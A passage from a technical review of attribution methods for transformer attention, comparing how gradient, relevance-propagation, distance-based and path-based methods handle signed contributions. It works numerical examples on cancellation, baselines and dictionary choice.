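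Cui, Fan and Chen (2026), in *Transformer Interpretability from Perspective of Attention and Gradient*, asked why nearly everyone keeps only the positive gradients. They suggest that later researchers may have inherited the practice, or may have tried the alternatives and got poor maps. To compare the options, they kept the structure of the generic method and changed only the treatment of the gradient:

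| Gradient | Term for each head | Result on images |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | $(\nabla A)^+ \odot A$ | Highlights the chosen class, often with some relevance on other objects |
| Complete | $\nabla A \odot A$ | Separates classes when several are present, but does poorly on a single object |
| Absolute | $\lvert\nabla A\rvert \odot A$ | Highlights objects of every class |

The absolute maps covered the recognisable objects and left out the background, whichever class Cui and colleagues chose. The size of each gradient still depends on the chosen class, so they go too far in thinking that these maps show where the model attends without the classifier's influence. The maps do confirm that the sign is needed to tell the classes apart. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) favours squared gradients unless a method deliberately uses the sign, since the sign of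 an integrated gradient can change with the size of the perturbation. Squaring may make a map more stable, but like taking the absolute value, it removes the sign needed to distinguish the classes.

Complete gradients worked well on photos of two animals. When Cui and colleagues used them to explain the class "zebra" in a picture of a zebra and an elephant, the zebra received positive scores and the elephant negative ones. The positive-only version tends to give the second animal some positive scores too.

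On a photo of a single snail, however, the complete version highlighted little more than the place where the head meets the shell. Cui and colleagues argue that all 1,000 classes rely on the same region of such an image, and that the other 999 together pull attention in a direction that is hard to interpret. This is doubtful because the gradient of the snail logit does not contain the other 999 logits. They could matter only indirectly, through how training shaped the layers all classes share.

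To fix this, they added a contrasting class by stitching a photo of another animal, such as a zebra, to the image. The map then covered the whole snail. But this map explains the model's response to the combined image, and may not explain its response to the snail alone.

Contrasting two logits avoids this problem. Cui and colleagues used such a contrast to examine a photo labelled "kite" (the bird of prey) that the model had classified as a bald eagle. The signed map showed the bird's white head as evidence for "kite". This made no sense until they looked through the training images and found many bald eagles in the kite category. A map of only the positive evidence for one class would not have shown which of the two classes the head favoured.

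Most of this evidence is visual. Cui and colleagues present selected images, each coloured relative to its own largest value. Their one quantitative comparison used 5,000 ImageNet photos, each stitched to a picture of a zebra, and tested complete gradients against the generic method only. The two methods performed about equally when the most relevant patches were masked first. Complete gradients did clearly better when the least relevant patches were masked first, and the model's accuracy even rose at the start because the zebra was masked before the rest of the image.

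The test on stitched zebra images shows that rectification loses useful information. After rectification, a patch that counts strongly against the class can score no lower than zero, the same as an empty patch of sky. The test can't show that complete gradients would do better on ordinary photos of one object, because the stitched images provide exactly the contrast that complete gradients need.

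### What distance-based methods discard

Some methods avoid gradients and never calculate an effect on a class. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, proposed one called ALTI. It uses the fact that the output $y_i$ of an attention block, including the residual connection and normalisation, is a sum of one vector $T_{ij}$ per input position, plus constants. ALTI gives position $j$ a large share if its vector lies close to the whole output:

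$$c_{ij} = \frac{\max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ij} \rVert_1\big)}{\sum_k \max\big(0,\ \lVert y_i \rVert_1 - \lVert y_i - T_{ik} \rVert_1\big)}$$

The double bars with subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. ALTI then multiplies the matrices of shares across layers, as rollout does with attention weights.

Suppose the output is (4, 2), the sum of (5, 1) from one position, (-2, 0) from a second and (1, 1) from a third. The output has an L1 norm of 6, and the three vectors lie at L1 distances of 2, 8 and 4 from it. Subtracting these distances from 6 gives 4, -2 and 2. ALTI sets the -2 to zero and divides by the total, which gives shares of 0.67, 0 and 0.33. The second position lowered the output's first entry from 6 to 4, yet it gets the same share as a position that contributed nothing.

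This zero means something different from a zero in the generic method. ALTI removes vectors that lie too far from the block's output, whether or not they lower any logit. A vector close to the output can lower the predicted class's logit and still get a large positive share from ALTI. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that ALTI ignores the classifier on top of the transformer and so can't explain individual classes.

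ALTI still did very well at finding influential words. When Ferrando and colleagues removed the words it ranked highest from Yelp reviews, BERT's probability for its original prediction fell by an average of 0.255, compared with 0.076 for rollout and 0.118 for the best other method. A ranking without signs can score well on this test because influential words mostly support the prediction. Most of the gradient-based scores in the comparison were also unsigned, because Ferrando and colleagues reduced each word's gradient to a length or an average of absolute values.

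## Adding signed contributions across positions, features and heads

An analyst who keeps the negative contributions usually still has to sum them with the positive ones, because a single prompt produces thousands of signed numbers, too many to read individually. Some totals equal a quantity in the model. Others are only summaries, which can be large for a component that has no effect and close to zero for one that has a large effect.

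The output contributions in the running example are -0.844, +0.343 and -0.013. Their total, -0.514, is what the head adds directly to the logit for "Yes". The positive part is 0.343, the negative part is -0.857, and the absolute total (ignoring signs) is about 1.20. With the attention weights frozen, the head would add +0.343 if the value vectors at A and C were zero, and -0.857 if only B's were zero. The absolute total is the distance between these two extremes.

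A cancellation ratio shows how much of the absolute total survives the addition:

$$\kappa = \frac{\big|\sum_j c_j\big|}{\sum_j |c_j|}$$

The ratio here is 0.514 divided by 1.20, or about 0.43. It is 1 when all contributions have the same sign and 0 when they cancel completely.

The ratio $\kappa$ also determines how much error in the contributions could reverse the sign of the total. If each contribution is wrong by at most a fraction $r$ of its size, the total is wrong by at most $r$ times the absolute total, so its sign cannot change as long as $r$ is smaller than $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.43$, errors of 40 percent in all three contributions could not make the head's total positive, but at $\kappa = 0.05$, errors of 6 percent could reverse the sign.

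Ratios are comparable only between sums split in the same way. If A and B were one phrase with a single contribution of -0.501, the ratio would rise to 1, even though the head would be doing the same thing. Splitting contributions more finely can lower the ratio but never raise it. A total should be reported with its positive and negative parts, the unit used to split it, and the size of anything omitted, such as biases or reconstruction errors.

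### What each sum equals

| Numbers added | Added over | What the total equals |
|---|---|---|
| Terms of an attention score | Feature pairs, for one query and key | The attention score, with bias and error terms |
| Attention scores | Keys, for one query | No quantity the model uses |
| Attention weights | Keys, for one query | 1 |
| Output contributions | Keys, for one query | The head's direct contribution to the output |
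| Attention weights | Queries, for one key | No quantity the model uses |
| Attention times gradient | Queries, for one key | The output's sensitivity to the size of the head's value vector there |
| Attention scores | Heads | No quantity the model uses |
| Output contributions | Heads | The heads' combined direct contribution |

A score is the sum of its terms over feature pairs, but the effects of those terms on the attention weight are not additive. In the example, removing the match term and the third term one at a time lowers key A's weight by a total of 0.555. Removing both at once leaves three equal scores and gives A a weight of 0.333, a loss of 0.510.

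Adding attention scores over keys is even less useful. The example's scores sum to 2.5, but adding a constant to every score could change this to any other sum without changing the attention weights. Summing each term over keys can also rank the terms in the reverse order of their effect on attention. The shared term sums to +6 but has no effect on attention. The match term has the largest effect on A's weight because it raises one key's score and lowers another's, but these opposite contributions cancel, so it sums to 0.

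Plots of how much attention each token receives often sum over queries. Masking inflates these sums for early tokens, because more queries can attend to them. In a 100-token text, a head that spread each query's attention equally over the available keys would give the first token a total of 5.19 and the last 0.01, despite having no preference for either.

Output contributions from different queries also go to different positions. The logits for the next token come from the last position, so only that query's row contributes to them directly. Attention times gradient avoids this problem because it measures all queries' effects on the same output $y$. For one head and one key $j$, the sum

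$$\sum_i \alpha_{ij}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \alpha_{ij}}$$

is the rate at which $y$ would change if the head's value vector at $j$ grew in proportion to its size for every query at once. It describes only small changes, but it does correspond to a change that someone could make.

Output contributions also add up across heads, but attention scores don't, since each head applies its own softmax. A linear combination of heads' attention patterns can have negative entries if a coefficient is negative, even though no head has a negative attention weight. In 2025, for example, researchers at Anthropic trained multitoken transcoders, substitute networks that can reproduce an attention layer's output from features. Each feature has its own attention pattern, which is a linear combination of the patterns of the layer's heads. Anthropic calls the list of coefficients a "head loading vector",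 which is not the same as the head loadings in an attribution graph.

### Averages over prompts

Averaging a head's signed contributions over prompts can hide its effect. For example, suppose that in one of the discordance heads that Kamath and colleagues found, the colour terms change the score for "banana" by -0.8 on yellow prompts and +0.8 on red ones. Over equal numbers of each, the average is 0, the same as for a head unaffected by colour. With 60 percent red prompts the average is +0.16, and with 40 percent it is -0.16, so its sign depends on the mix of prompts in the dataset.

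The average absolute value is 0.8 in all these mixtures, which shows that the head is active. To find out when its sign changes, the analyst has to split the prompts by context, and a wide spread around a small average is a good reason to do so. The Pythia-6.9B head mentioned earlier, whose average logit difference was close to zero, is a real example.

Using more varied text does not solve the problem. Anthropic's *HeadVis* cites earlier findings that heads can behave quite differently on broad data than on specific datasets. A narrow dataset may include only one of a head's two signs, and positive and negative contributions may cancel when averaged over a broad one.

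### Token pairs in two-input encoders

Signed sums over pairs of tokens also appeared in work on models that compare two texts. A sentence transformer turns each text into one vector and scores the similarity of the two vectors, often with a dot product, so the score resembles an attention score without a softmax. *An Attribution Method for Siamese Encoders* (Möller, Nikolaev and Padó, 2023) divided this score among pairs of tokens, with one token from each text in every pair.

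They extended integrated gradients to two inputs. For each text, they moved in small steps from a reference made of padding tokens to the actual text, and averaged the encoder's sensitivity to every input entry along the way. If $J_a$ and $J_b$ are these averaged sensitivities, and $r_a$ and $r_b$ are the references for texts $a$ and $b$, the attribution for one pair of input entries is

$$A_{mn} = (a-r_a)_m \,(J_a^{\top}J_b)_{mn}\,(b-r_b)_n$$

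All the signed contributions add up to the similarity score. Each token has many features, so Möller and colleagues summed over them to get one signed number per token pair. If each token had 768 features, each cell in the resulting matrix would be the sum of 768 × 768 = 589,824 terms. A cell near zero could mean that the pair hardly matters, or that large terms of opposite sign cancelled.

The formula gives an exact total only if the reference scores zero against every text, so Möller and colleagues shifted the embeddings, replaced cosine similarity with a dot product, and fine-tuned the model again. The attributions therefore explain the adjusted model rather than the original. The best adjusted model's predictions had a rank correlation of 85.9 with human similarity ratings, compared with 87.6 for its standard counterpart. For representations in the middle of the network, the sum came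 close to the score with 50 to 1,000 steps, but for the adjusted model's early layers the error had not begun to converge after 2,500.

When Möller and colleagues attributed similarity scores for 1,000 pairs of sentences to layer 11, 38 percent of the attributions were negative. In one example, the word "poorly" reversed the meaning of a sentence and lowered the similarity score. When they attributed the same score to the encoder's output representation instead, 95 percent of the attributions were positive, and the negative effect of "poorly" no longer appeared. The proportion of negative attributions therefore depends on which layer the analyst attributes the score to.

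This experiment also shows why the largest contributions cannot substitute for the total. The top 5 percent of token pairs by absolute value summed to 77 percent of the score on average, but with a standard deviation of 133 percentage points, and in some cases the partial sum had the wrong sign. To bring the standard deviation below 5 percent, Möller and colleagues had to include at least 78 percent of all pairs. Many small contributions can outweigh a few large ones. For example, one contribution of +0.5 and a hundred of -0.01 sum to -0.5, but the ten largest in absolute value sum to +0.41.

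### Keeping vectors until the end

Rollout and ALTI lose information by reducing each token's contribution to a single number at every layer, and then multiply the layers together. *DecompX* (2023) keeps each token's contribution as a vector until the classifier. At every position and layer, the hidden state is a sum of vectors, one for each input token. DecompX passes each vector through the layer separately, using the actual attention weights and a linear approximation of each non-linear step. The classifier then turns each vector into a signed number, and these numbers add up to the class logit.

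Suppose a middle position receives the vector (2, 0) from one token and (-2, 1) from another, and the next layer uses only the second entry. The first token has no effect on what follows. A method that divides credit in proportion to the vectors' lengths still gives it 47 percent, and tracing credit through later layers can't correct this because the method has discarded the vectors' directions. A method that keeps the vectors attributes 0 of the next layer's input to the first token and 1 to the second.

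In *DecompX*, the token contributions sum to a real logit, but how that logit is divided among tokens depends on two choices. The first is the rule for distributing biases, which belong to no token. The second is the linear approximation used for each non-linear step. It is exact only for the whole sum, and another approximation with the same total could divide it differently.

Attributions that add up exactly to a model's output do not always make a useful map. In *SkipPLUS*, Mehri, Fayyaz and colleagues (2024) applied *DecompX* to vision transformers and got noisy maps when they started at the first layers. They got better maps by starting at each layer from the middle of the network onwards and adding the results together. On photos and bone X-rays, this version did better than all the other methods they tested on nearly every measure. But if each map adds up to the class logit, twelve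 of them add up to twelve times the logit. The combined scores are useful for ranking image patches, but they no longer measure how much of the logit each patch contributed.

### Routes without signs

Information flow routes, a method by Javier Ferrando and Elena Voita, discards signs to give a simple picture of the whole model. The method treats each token's representation at each layer as a node in a graph and each operation between them as an edge. Starting from the final representation, it traces back through the layers and keeps only the edges whose importance exceeds a threshold. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *LM Transparency Tool*, built an interactive viewer around the method and reported that it runs about 100 times as fast as typical methods that replace activations one at a time.

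The viewer shows an attention map and a contribution map for each head. Tufanov and colleagues explain that the weights in the attention map always sum to 1, while the contributions sum to the head's overall importance at that step. That importance measures how much of the attention layer's update came from the head. It does not show whether the update raised or lowered the predicted word's logit, so a head that suppresses the prediction can have as large a contribution as one that promotes it. A separate list shows which words a selected head promotes and suppresses, but the method does not use this information to choose which edges to keep.

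The routes work better for a broad survey than for explaining one decision. *The Same But Different* (2024), which compares how models process different languages, found the method convenient because it doesn't need pairs of nearly identical prompts. It also cautions that the routes tend to include more generic components and form larger circuits than path patching does. Path patching measures the effect of replacing activations along chosen connections. The study therefore used both methods.

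### UNPACK and the problem of near-zero totals

Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Every Component is a Lookup*, criticize information flow routes for lacking signs and following only the value pathway. Their method, UNPACK, uses a single run of the model to produce signed paths that can also run through the query and key sides of a head.

UNPACK starts with the direct contribution of every component to a chosen logit. It divides a head's contribution among the positions the head attended to, then divides each position's share among the earlier components that wrote there. The best-performing version sends one third of the credit through each of the query, key and value inputs. The process repeats until all paths reach the initial token vectors. Each path carries a signed number, and a token's credit is the sum of the numbers on the paths that end at it. Chen and colleagues chose the equal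 thirds, so the credit depends partly on a rule that isn't in the model.

#### Standard deviation instead of a sum

Chen and colleagues also summarized how strongly an earlier component drives a head's attention in one number, the standard deviation of the component's score contributions across keys. Unlike a plain sum, it is zero whenever the component contributes the same amount to every key. If each term in the running example came from a different component, the standard deviations would be 0 for the shared term, 0.82 for the match term and 0.94 for the third term.

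The ordinary standard deviation is much better than the sums of +6, 0 and -3.5, but it still ranks the third term above the match term, even though the match term moves more attention. It counts all keys equally, and the third term stands out mainly at key C, which receives only 4 percent of the attention. Weighting the keys by attention corrects the order, giving 0.65 for the match term and 0.40 for the third term. Neither version has a sign, so a component that draws attention to A and one that draws it away equally strongly have the same standard deviation.

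Chen and colleagues checked their scores by removing each component's output from the input to later attention layers in five Pythia models. Within a layer, the scores had an average rank correlation of 0.72 to 0.86 with the resulting increase in prediction error. However, they describe the attention score in this test as a sum of absolute mean contributions, so the result may not support using the standard deviation.

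#### A floor under the denominator

UNPACK divides credit in proportion to signed contributions, which becomes unstable when they nearly cancel. If two contributions are +1.00 and -0.99, their total is 0.01, and dividing by it gives shares of +100 and -99. After several layers, a few paths can end up with far more credit than the logit could justify. Chen and colleagues therefore replace the total of the contributions $r_j$ with

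$$\text{sign}\Big(\sum_j r_j\Big)\cdot\max\Big(\Big|\sum_j r_j\Big|,\ \beta\sum_j |r_j|\Big)$$

with $\beta$ set to 0.8. The shares in this case become +0.63 and -0.62.

The floor applies whenever the cancellation ratio is below $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.8$, this happens when the smaller side exceeds one ninth of the larger. The running example has a ratio of 0.43, so the floor applies and the three keys would receive -0.452, +0.184 and -0.007, which add up to -0.275 instead of -0.514. Nearly half of the head's contribution would be missing from the paths, so UNPACK's token credits generally do not add up to the logit.

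Even with the floor, a constant that has no effect on the head can reverse the sign of a path's credit. This happens because, on the key side, UNPACK divides credit in proportion to the terms of the attention score without first removing what is constant across keys. At key A, the match term of +1 receives a share of +0.36. If the shared term were -1 at every key instead of +2, the attention weights would be the same, but A's score would fall to -0.5 and the match term's share would become -0.50.

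#### Two mentions of one name

The main test of UNPACK's signs used indirect object identification. In "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", the answer is "Alice". The second "Bob" could promote "Bob" by copying, but it also makes the name a repeat, which helps to suppress it. Chen and colleagues divided the logit difference ("Bob" minus "Alice") among the tokens and compared the shares assigned to the two mentions of "Bob".

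They used control prompts with three different names, so that nothing was repeated. At the position of the second "Bob", they measured how much the third name contributed to its own logit (a copying control) and to the logit of another name in the prompt (an unrelated-name control). These are the averages over 100 prompts, as percentages of the total positive credit:

| Model | Copying control | Second mention | Unrelated-name control | First mention | First minus second |
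|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +23.9 | +7.3 | +8.7 | +22.2 | +14.9 |
| Pythia-160M | +30.9 | +1.5 | +14.1 | +26.2 | +24.7 |
| Pythia-410M | +19.9 | -18.1 | +1.9 | +48.8 | +66.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | +15.5 | -39.6 | +4.4 | +41.3 | +80.9 |
| Pythia-2.8B | +32.5 | +3.4 | +5.1 | +35.1 | +31.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | +14.7 | -29.3 | +4.1 | +33.9 | +63.2 |

In every model, the second mention received much less credit than the copying control. This comparison is better evidence than the gap between the two mentions, because the first mention is at a different position and has no control. In GPT-2 small, the second mention's credit of +7.3 is close to the +8.7 for an unrelated name. On its own, that could mean that the second "Bob" has no special effect, but the copying control makes it more likely that promotion and suppression nearly cancel there.

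Chen and colleagues suggest that Pythia-2.8B has a less structured circuit for this task because its gap is narrower than in the three models where the second mention has negative credit. But the second mention's credit falls from +32.5 in the copying control to +3.4, slightly less than an unrelated name receives. Suppression seems to be present in this model too, but too weak to outweigh copying.

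The floor can change the sign of the result. On ten prompts with GPT-2 small, the first mention received 10.0 points more than the second at the usual setting of 0.8, and the gap was about the same at all settings from 0.6 upwards. With no floor, which preserves the totals exactly, the gap was -37.3, the wrong sign. A floor of 0.1 was enough to correct it. This supports having some floor, but the researchers could recognise the right sign only because earlier work had explained the task. They did not test UNPACK on any other task.

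#### Adding up paths

UNPACK can also start from a head instead of a logit and rank the earlier heads that feed into it. Chen and colleagues used it to look for three known connections in GPT-2 small. When they followed only the relevant query, key or value input, a head from the expected group appeared in at least 95 percent of the traces, with a median rank between 1 and 3.

This ranking uses the sum of the absolute credit of all paths through a component. This prevents opposing paths from cancelling, but it favours components that lie on many paths. A thousand paths with credit of magnitude 0.001, half positive and half negative, have a signed total of 0 and an absolute total of 1. Chen and colleagues found that feed-forward layers and early attention heads accumulate large scores this way without being especially relevant. Following only one type of input reduces the problem, but the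 analyst has to know in advance which type to follow.

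## How the attribution method can change a sign

Most of the conflicting signs discussed so far came from measuring different quantities, such as an attention score and a logit. But two methods can also give the same input opposite signs for the same quantity in the same model, which makes it harder to treat a sign as a fact about the model. Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

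### Four methods and their questions

Let $f$ be the quantity to explain and $x_i$ one of its inputs. Gradient times input is

$$x_i \, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}$$

and tells us how fast $f$ would change if the input grew in proportion to its current size. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe it as a reasonable starting point, because people who debug linear models already look at each coefficient times its feature value.

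They proposed integrated gradients instead, which compares the input with a baseline $x'$:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x_i') \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + t(x - x')\big)\, dt$$

Integrated gradients measures how much of the change from $f(x')$ to $f(x)$ is due to $x_i$ when all inputs move together in a straight line from the baseline $x'$ to their actual values $x$. The attributions always add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property called completeness.

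Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, starts from the output and works backwards. In a linear layer, input $i$ contributes $z_{ij} = x_i W_{ij}$ to unit $j$ and receives the same proportion of that unit's relevance:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_k z_{kj}} R_j$$

LRP calculates how the output would divide among the inputs if every layer distributed its relevance by fixed local rules. In practice, a small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.

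Leave-one-out is $f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i})$, the output minus the output without input $i$. It measures how much input $i$ changes the output while the other inputs stay in place.

For a linear function, with zero as both the baseline and the replacement value, all four methods give the coefficient times the input. For a non-linear function, the methods can disagree even with only one input. For example, $f(x) = 3x - x^2$ is 2 at $x = 2$ and 0 at $x = 0$, so integrated gradients and leave-one-out both give +2 at $x = 2$. The gradient there is -1, so gradient times input gives -2. Both signs are right, because raising $x$ from 0 to 2 increases the output, but raising it further would lower the output.

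Gradient times input depends on where the input's scale places zero, even though the method has no explicit baseline. A temperature of -5 degrees Celsius is 23 degrees Fahrenheit, so changing the unit reverses the sign of the attribution without changing the prediction.

### One product, two baselines

An attention score is a sum of products of query and key values. For example, a query value of 2 and a key value of -3 have a product of -6.

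| Method | Query | Key | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | -6 | -6 | -12 |
| Leave-one-out, replacing with zero | -6 | -6 | -12 |
| LRP, splitting the product equally | -3 | -3 | -6 |
| Integrated gradients from query 0, key 0 | -3 | -3 | -6 |
| Integrated gradients from query 3, key -3 | +3 | 0 | +3 |

At the second baseline the product is -9, so it rises by 3 to reach -6. The key doesn't change, so its attribution is zero. The query falls from 3 to 2, which raises the score because the key is negative, so the query's attribution is +3. This +3 and the query's earlier -3 both belong to complete attributions, but for changes from different baselines. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) explain in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that, because of completeness, a sign indicates whether the input contributed to an increase or a decrease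 from the baseline.

For a product, the integral simplifies to

$$\text{IG}_q = (q - q')\,\frac{k + k'}{2}$$

*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) splits integrated gradients in general into the same two factors, the input's difference from the baseline and the accumulated gradient. Reversing the sign of either factor alone reverses the sign of the attribution.

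Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline where the output is close to zero, so that the attributions divide up the output itself. Different baselines can meet this condition and still give different signs. With a baseline query of 0 and a baseline key of 5, the product also starts at 0 and ends at -6, but the query now receives +2 and the key -8.

The path can also change the sign. From this baseline, the query gets +10 if it changes before the key and -6 if it changes after. The straight line gives +2, the average of the two, which is also the query's Shapley value (the average effect of changing an input over all possible orders). Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that certain sets of axioms single out integrated gradients, but these proofs take the baseline as given. One of their axioms forbids negative attributions when the output never falls as the inputs move from baseline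 to actual values, whatever route they take. It doesn't apply here because the output falls when the query changes after the key.

The analyst therefore needs a reason for choosing a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues suggest an all-zero embedding for text, but a query vector of zeros would score every key at 0 and spread attention equally, which may never happen in normal use. For the yellow-banana prompt, the query from the red-banana prompt would be a more natural baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes an explicit baseline as an advantage because it makes the question clear, but cautions against baselines that never occur in practice.

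The choice of baseline has a large effect even when signs are ignored. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that integrated-gradients maps for 500 ImageNet photos scored 0.156 for quality with an all-zero baseline and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photo.

With generated text, the analyst also has to decide what to hold fixed. Suppose a word in the prompt led the model to write "not" a few tokens earlier. An attribution for the next token that treats "not" as a given input leaves out the influence the prompt word had through "not". *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating attributions to the model's own earlier tokens as answers to a question about the prompt.

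### Relevance propagation against leave-one-out

Leave-one-out needs a separate run of the model for every token, so researchers often want a substitute that takes less computation. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng et al., 2025) tested whether LRP could be one.

The usual LRP rule for multiplication gives each factor half of the relevance, so the scores for a product of three numbers depend on the order of multiplication. For $2 \times 3 \times 4 = 24$, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network computes $(2 \times 3) \times 4$, and 12, 6 and 6 if it computes $2 \times (3 \times 4)$. Leave-one-out gives 24 for each number in both networks, since setting any of them to zero makes the product zero.

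Regrouping changes only the sizes of the scores here, but it can change their signs in self-attention, where the same token supplies a query, a key and a value. Without softmax, a network can compute attention as $(QK^{\top})V$ or as $Q(K^{\top}V)$. With the first grouping, LRP assigns a quarter of each term to the query, a quarter to the key and half to the value. With the second, it assigns half to the query and a quarter to each of the others. Suppose the terms in which a token supplies the query add up to +8, and those in which it supplies the key and value to another token's query add up to -5. The token's score is $2 - 3.75 = -1.75$ with the first grouping and $4 - 2.5 = +1.5$ with the second, although both networks compute the same function.

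You et al. built two such networks with identical weights and trained them to recognise handwritten digits. The maps from AttnLRP, a recent version of LRP for transformers, had an average correlation of 0.79 between the two networks, while leave-one-out and integrated gradients each gave identical maps for both. However, integrated gradients had a correlation of -0.37 with leave-one-out, so two methods can both be independent of the implementation and still disagree. Ordinary attention has a softmax between the two multiplications, which rules out this regrouping, so the experiment does not show how large the problem is in real transformers.

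#### Two ways to treat softmax

AttnLRP sends half of a head's relevance to the values and half to the attention weights. The weights' half continues through the softmax to the scores, then to the queries and keys. An older version, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values.

The two can disagree about signs. In the running example, suppose that the value effects of keys A, B and C are +0.5, +4.5 and +1.2, with the same attention as before. Suppose also that the head has no offsets and that the query comes from another token. The token at key A then receives:

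| Method | Attribution to A |
|---|---|
| CP-LRP | +0.42 |
| AttnLRP | -0.05 |
| Gradient times input | -0.60 |
| Leave-one-out, by masking A | -2.63 |

A's value raises the output a little, but A also takes most of the attention away from B, whose value would raise the output much more. CP-LRP counts only A's value. Masking A removes that value but also frees A's attention for the other keys, so the output rises from 0.99 to 3.61.

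*Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2025) derives the gradient for a one-layer model of this kind. The gradient has one part for the token's value and another for how far that value lies from the attention-weighted average. For A, multiplying these parts by the input gives +0.42 and -1.03, so the total is negative. The paper also shows that seven explanation methods give different results on one short sentence, even with a single layer.

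AttnLRP's softmax rule has another weakness. If $R(\alpha_j)$ is the relevance of an attention weight, the score receives

$$R(s_j) = s_j \Big( R(\alpha_j) - \alpha_j \sum_k R(\alpha_k) \Big)$$

Because the rule multiplies by the score, adding the same constant to every score can reverse an attribution's sign, even though it has no effect on attention. In the example, A's score receives -0.51, but it receives +0.10 if every score is 3 lower. This changes a map over the scores. A map over the input tokens need not change if the constant comes from the head's key offset, because LRP can assign the difference to that offset.

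#### What the correlations measure

You and colleagues then tested BERT on single sentences from film reviews (SST) and on full reviews (IMDB). They masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the predicted class's logit. These are the average correlations between each method's attributions and those changes:

| Method | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | -0.05 | 0.00 |
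| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 |

They conclude that the softmax rule is a major source of error. The gain on SST is large, but CP-LRP also gives the values all of the relevance instead of half, so the comparison does not isolate the softmax rule. CP-LRP's advantage is also an empirical result about BERT on these sentences. As key A shows, holding attention fixed is not guaranteed to bring an attribution closer to leave-one-out.

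You et al. replaced AttnLRP's treatment of attention with CP-LRP's in only some of the 12 layers. On SST, changing the last six layers raised the correlation to 0.55, slightly more than changing all 12. Among single-layer changes, the tenth layer gave the highest correlation, 0.32. Their claim that the middle and later layers benefit most fits SST better than IMDB. On IMDB, changing only the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, while changing the first seven raised it to 0.30.

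The study measures correlation, which can be high even when signs differ. For example, suppose leave-one-out gives three tokens 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and another method gives them 0.9, 0.3 and -0.2. The correlation is 0.998, yet the third token counts as helpful only under leave-one-out. You and colleagues also normalised every map to sum to 1. If they divided by the signed total, they reversed every sign in any map with a negative total. Liu and colleagues' violation test does check signs. They distinguish "importance correlation", which concerns the sizes of attributions, from "polarity consistency", which concerns their signs.

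Leave-one-out is also an imperfect standard. If "great" and "excellent" each suffice for a positive verdict, removing either word alone changes nothing, so both receive 0. When You and colleagues removed many tokens in order of attribution, both versions of LRP separated relevant from irrelevant tokens better than leave-one-out, by a small margin on SST and a large one on IMDB.

Several attribution methods can agree and still all be wrong, because they can miss the same effects. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie (2026) tested attributions to sparse-autoencoder features from several methods, including SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. The methods' results correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80 but agreed poorly with the features' measured effects. In pairs of texts that differed only by an inserted or deleted sentiment signal,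 attribution detected insertions fairly well (0.79, where 0.5 is chance) but deletions hardly at all (0.52).

### The same score from another dictionary

In a QK attribution, the features themselves are a further choice. Suppose that a key-side vector is (1, 1) and that the query makes the head's score equal to its first entry, so the score is +1. Two dictionaries can both rebuild the vector exactly from two active features:

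| Dictionary | Active features | Terms of the score |
|---|---|---|
| First | (3, 0) and (-2, 1) | +3 and -2 |
| Second | (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0) | +0.5 and +0.5 |

An analyst would report strong attraction and strong inhibition using the first dictionary, but no inhibition using the second. Neither the reconstruction error nor the number of active features gives a reason to prefer one account over the other.

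Deleting a feature also doesn't show which dictionary is better. Removing (-2, 1) raises the score to 3, and removing (0.5, 0) lowers it to 0.5, so both dictionaries give the correct effect of deleting their own features. Testing other prompts would be more informative. If the model sometimes produces (3, 0) without (-2, 1), and never produces the second dictionary's features separately, the first dictionary describes the model better.

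Such evidence is scarce when features are correlated. If (3, 0) and (-2, 1) always occur together in the same proportion, no prompt can distinguish them from a single feature, (1, 1), with a term of +1. Training a sparse autoencoder favors the single feature, because it reconstructs the vector with one active entry instead of two. The inhibitory term of -2 then disappears from the list. A dictionary can also do the reverse, splitting something the model always uses as a unit into parts with opposite signs.

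Error terms can also make the score's sign differ from that of the labeled features' total. If the features' terms add up to -0.5 and the terms involving reconstruction error add up to +1.5, the score is +1 even though the features' total is negative. Even an error that is small compared with the score may contain the main inhibitory influence on the key, if the dictionary has no feature for that influence. Analysts should therefore compare the error terms with the individual term they want to interpret, as well as with the total.

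### Matched and mismatched conditions

The contrastive covariance method of Lee and colleagues avoids training a dictionary, and it uses the words "positive" and "negative" in another sense. The researcher chooses a feature, such as the category of an item in a list, and pairs each query with two kinds of key. In the positive condition the key matches the query on that feature, and in the negative condition it doesn't. Averaging the products of query and key entries gives one matrix for each condition, and the method subtracts one from the other:

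$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{match}] - \mathbb{E}[q k^{\top} \mid \text{mismatch}]$$

The strongest singular directions of $\Delta C$ show where the head represents the feature on each side.

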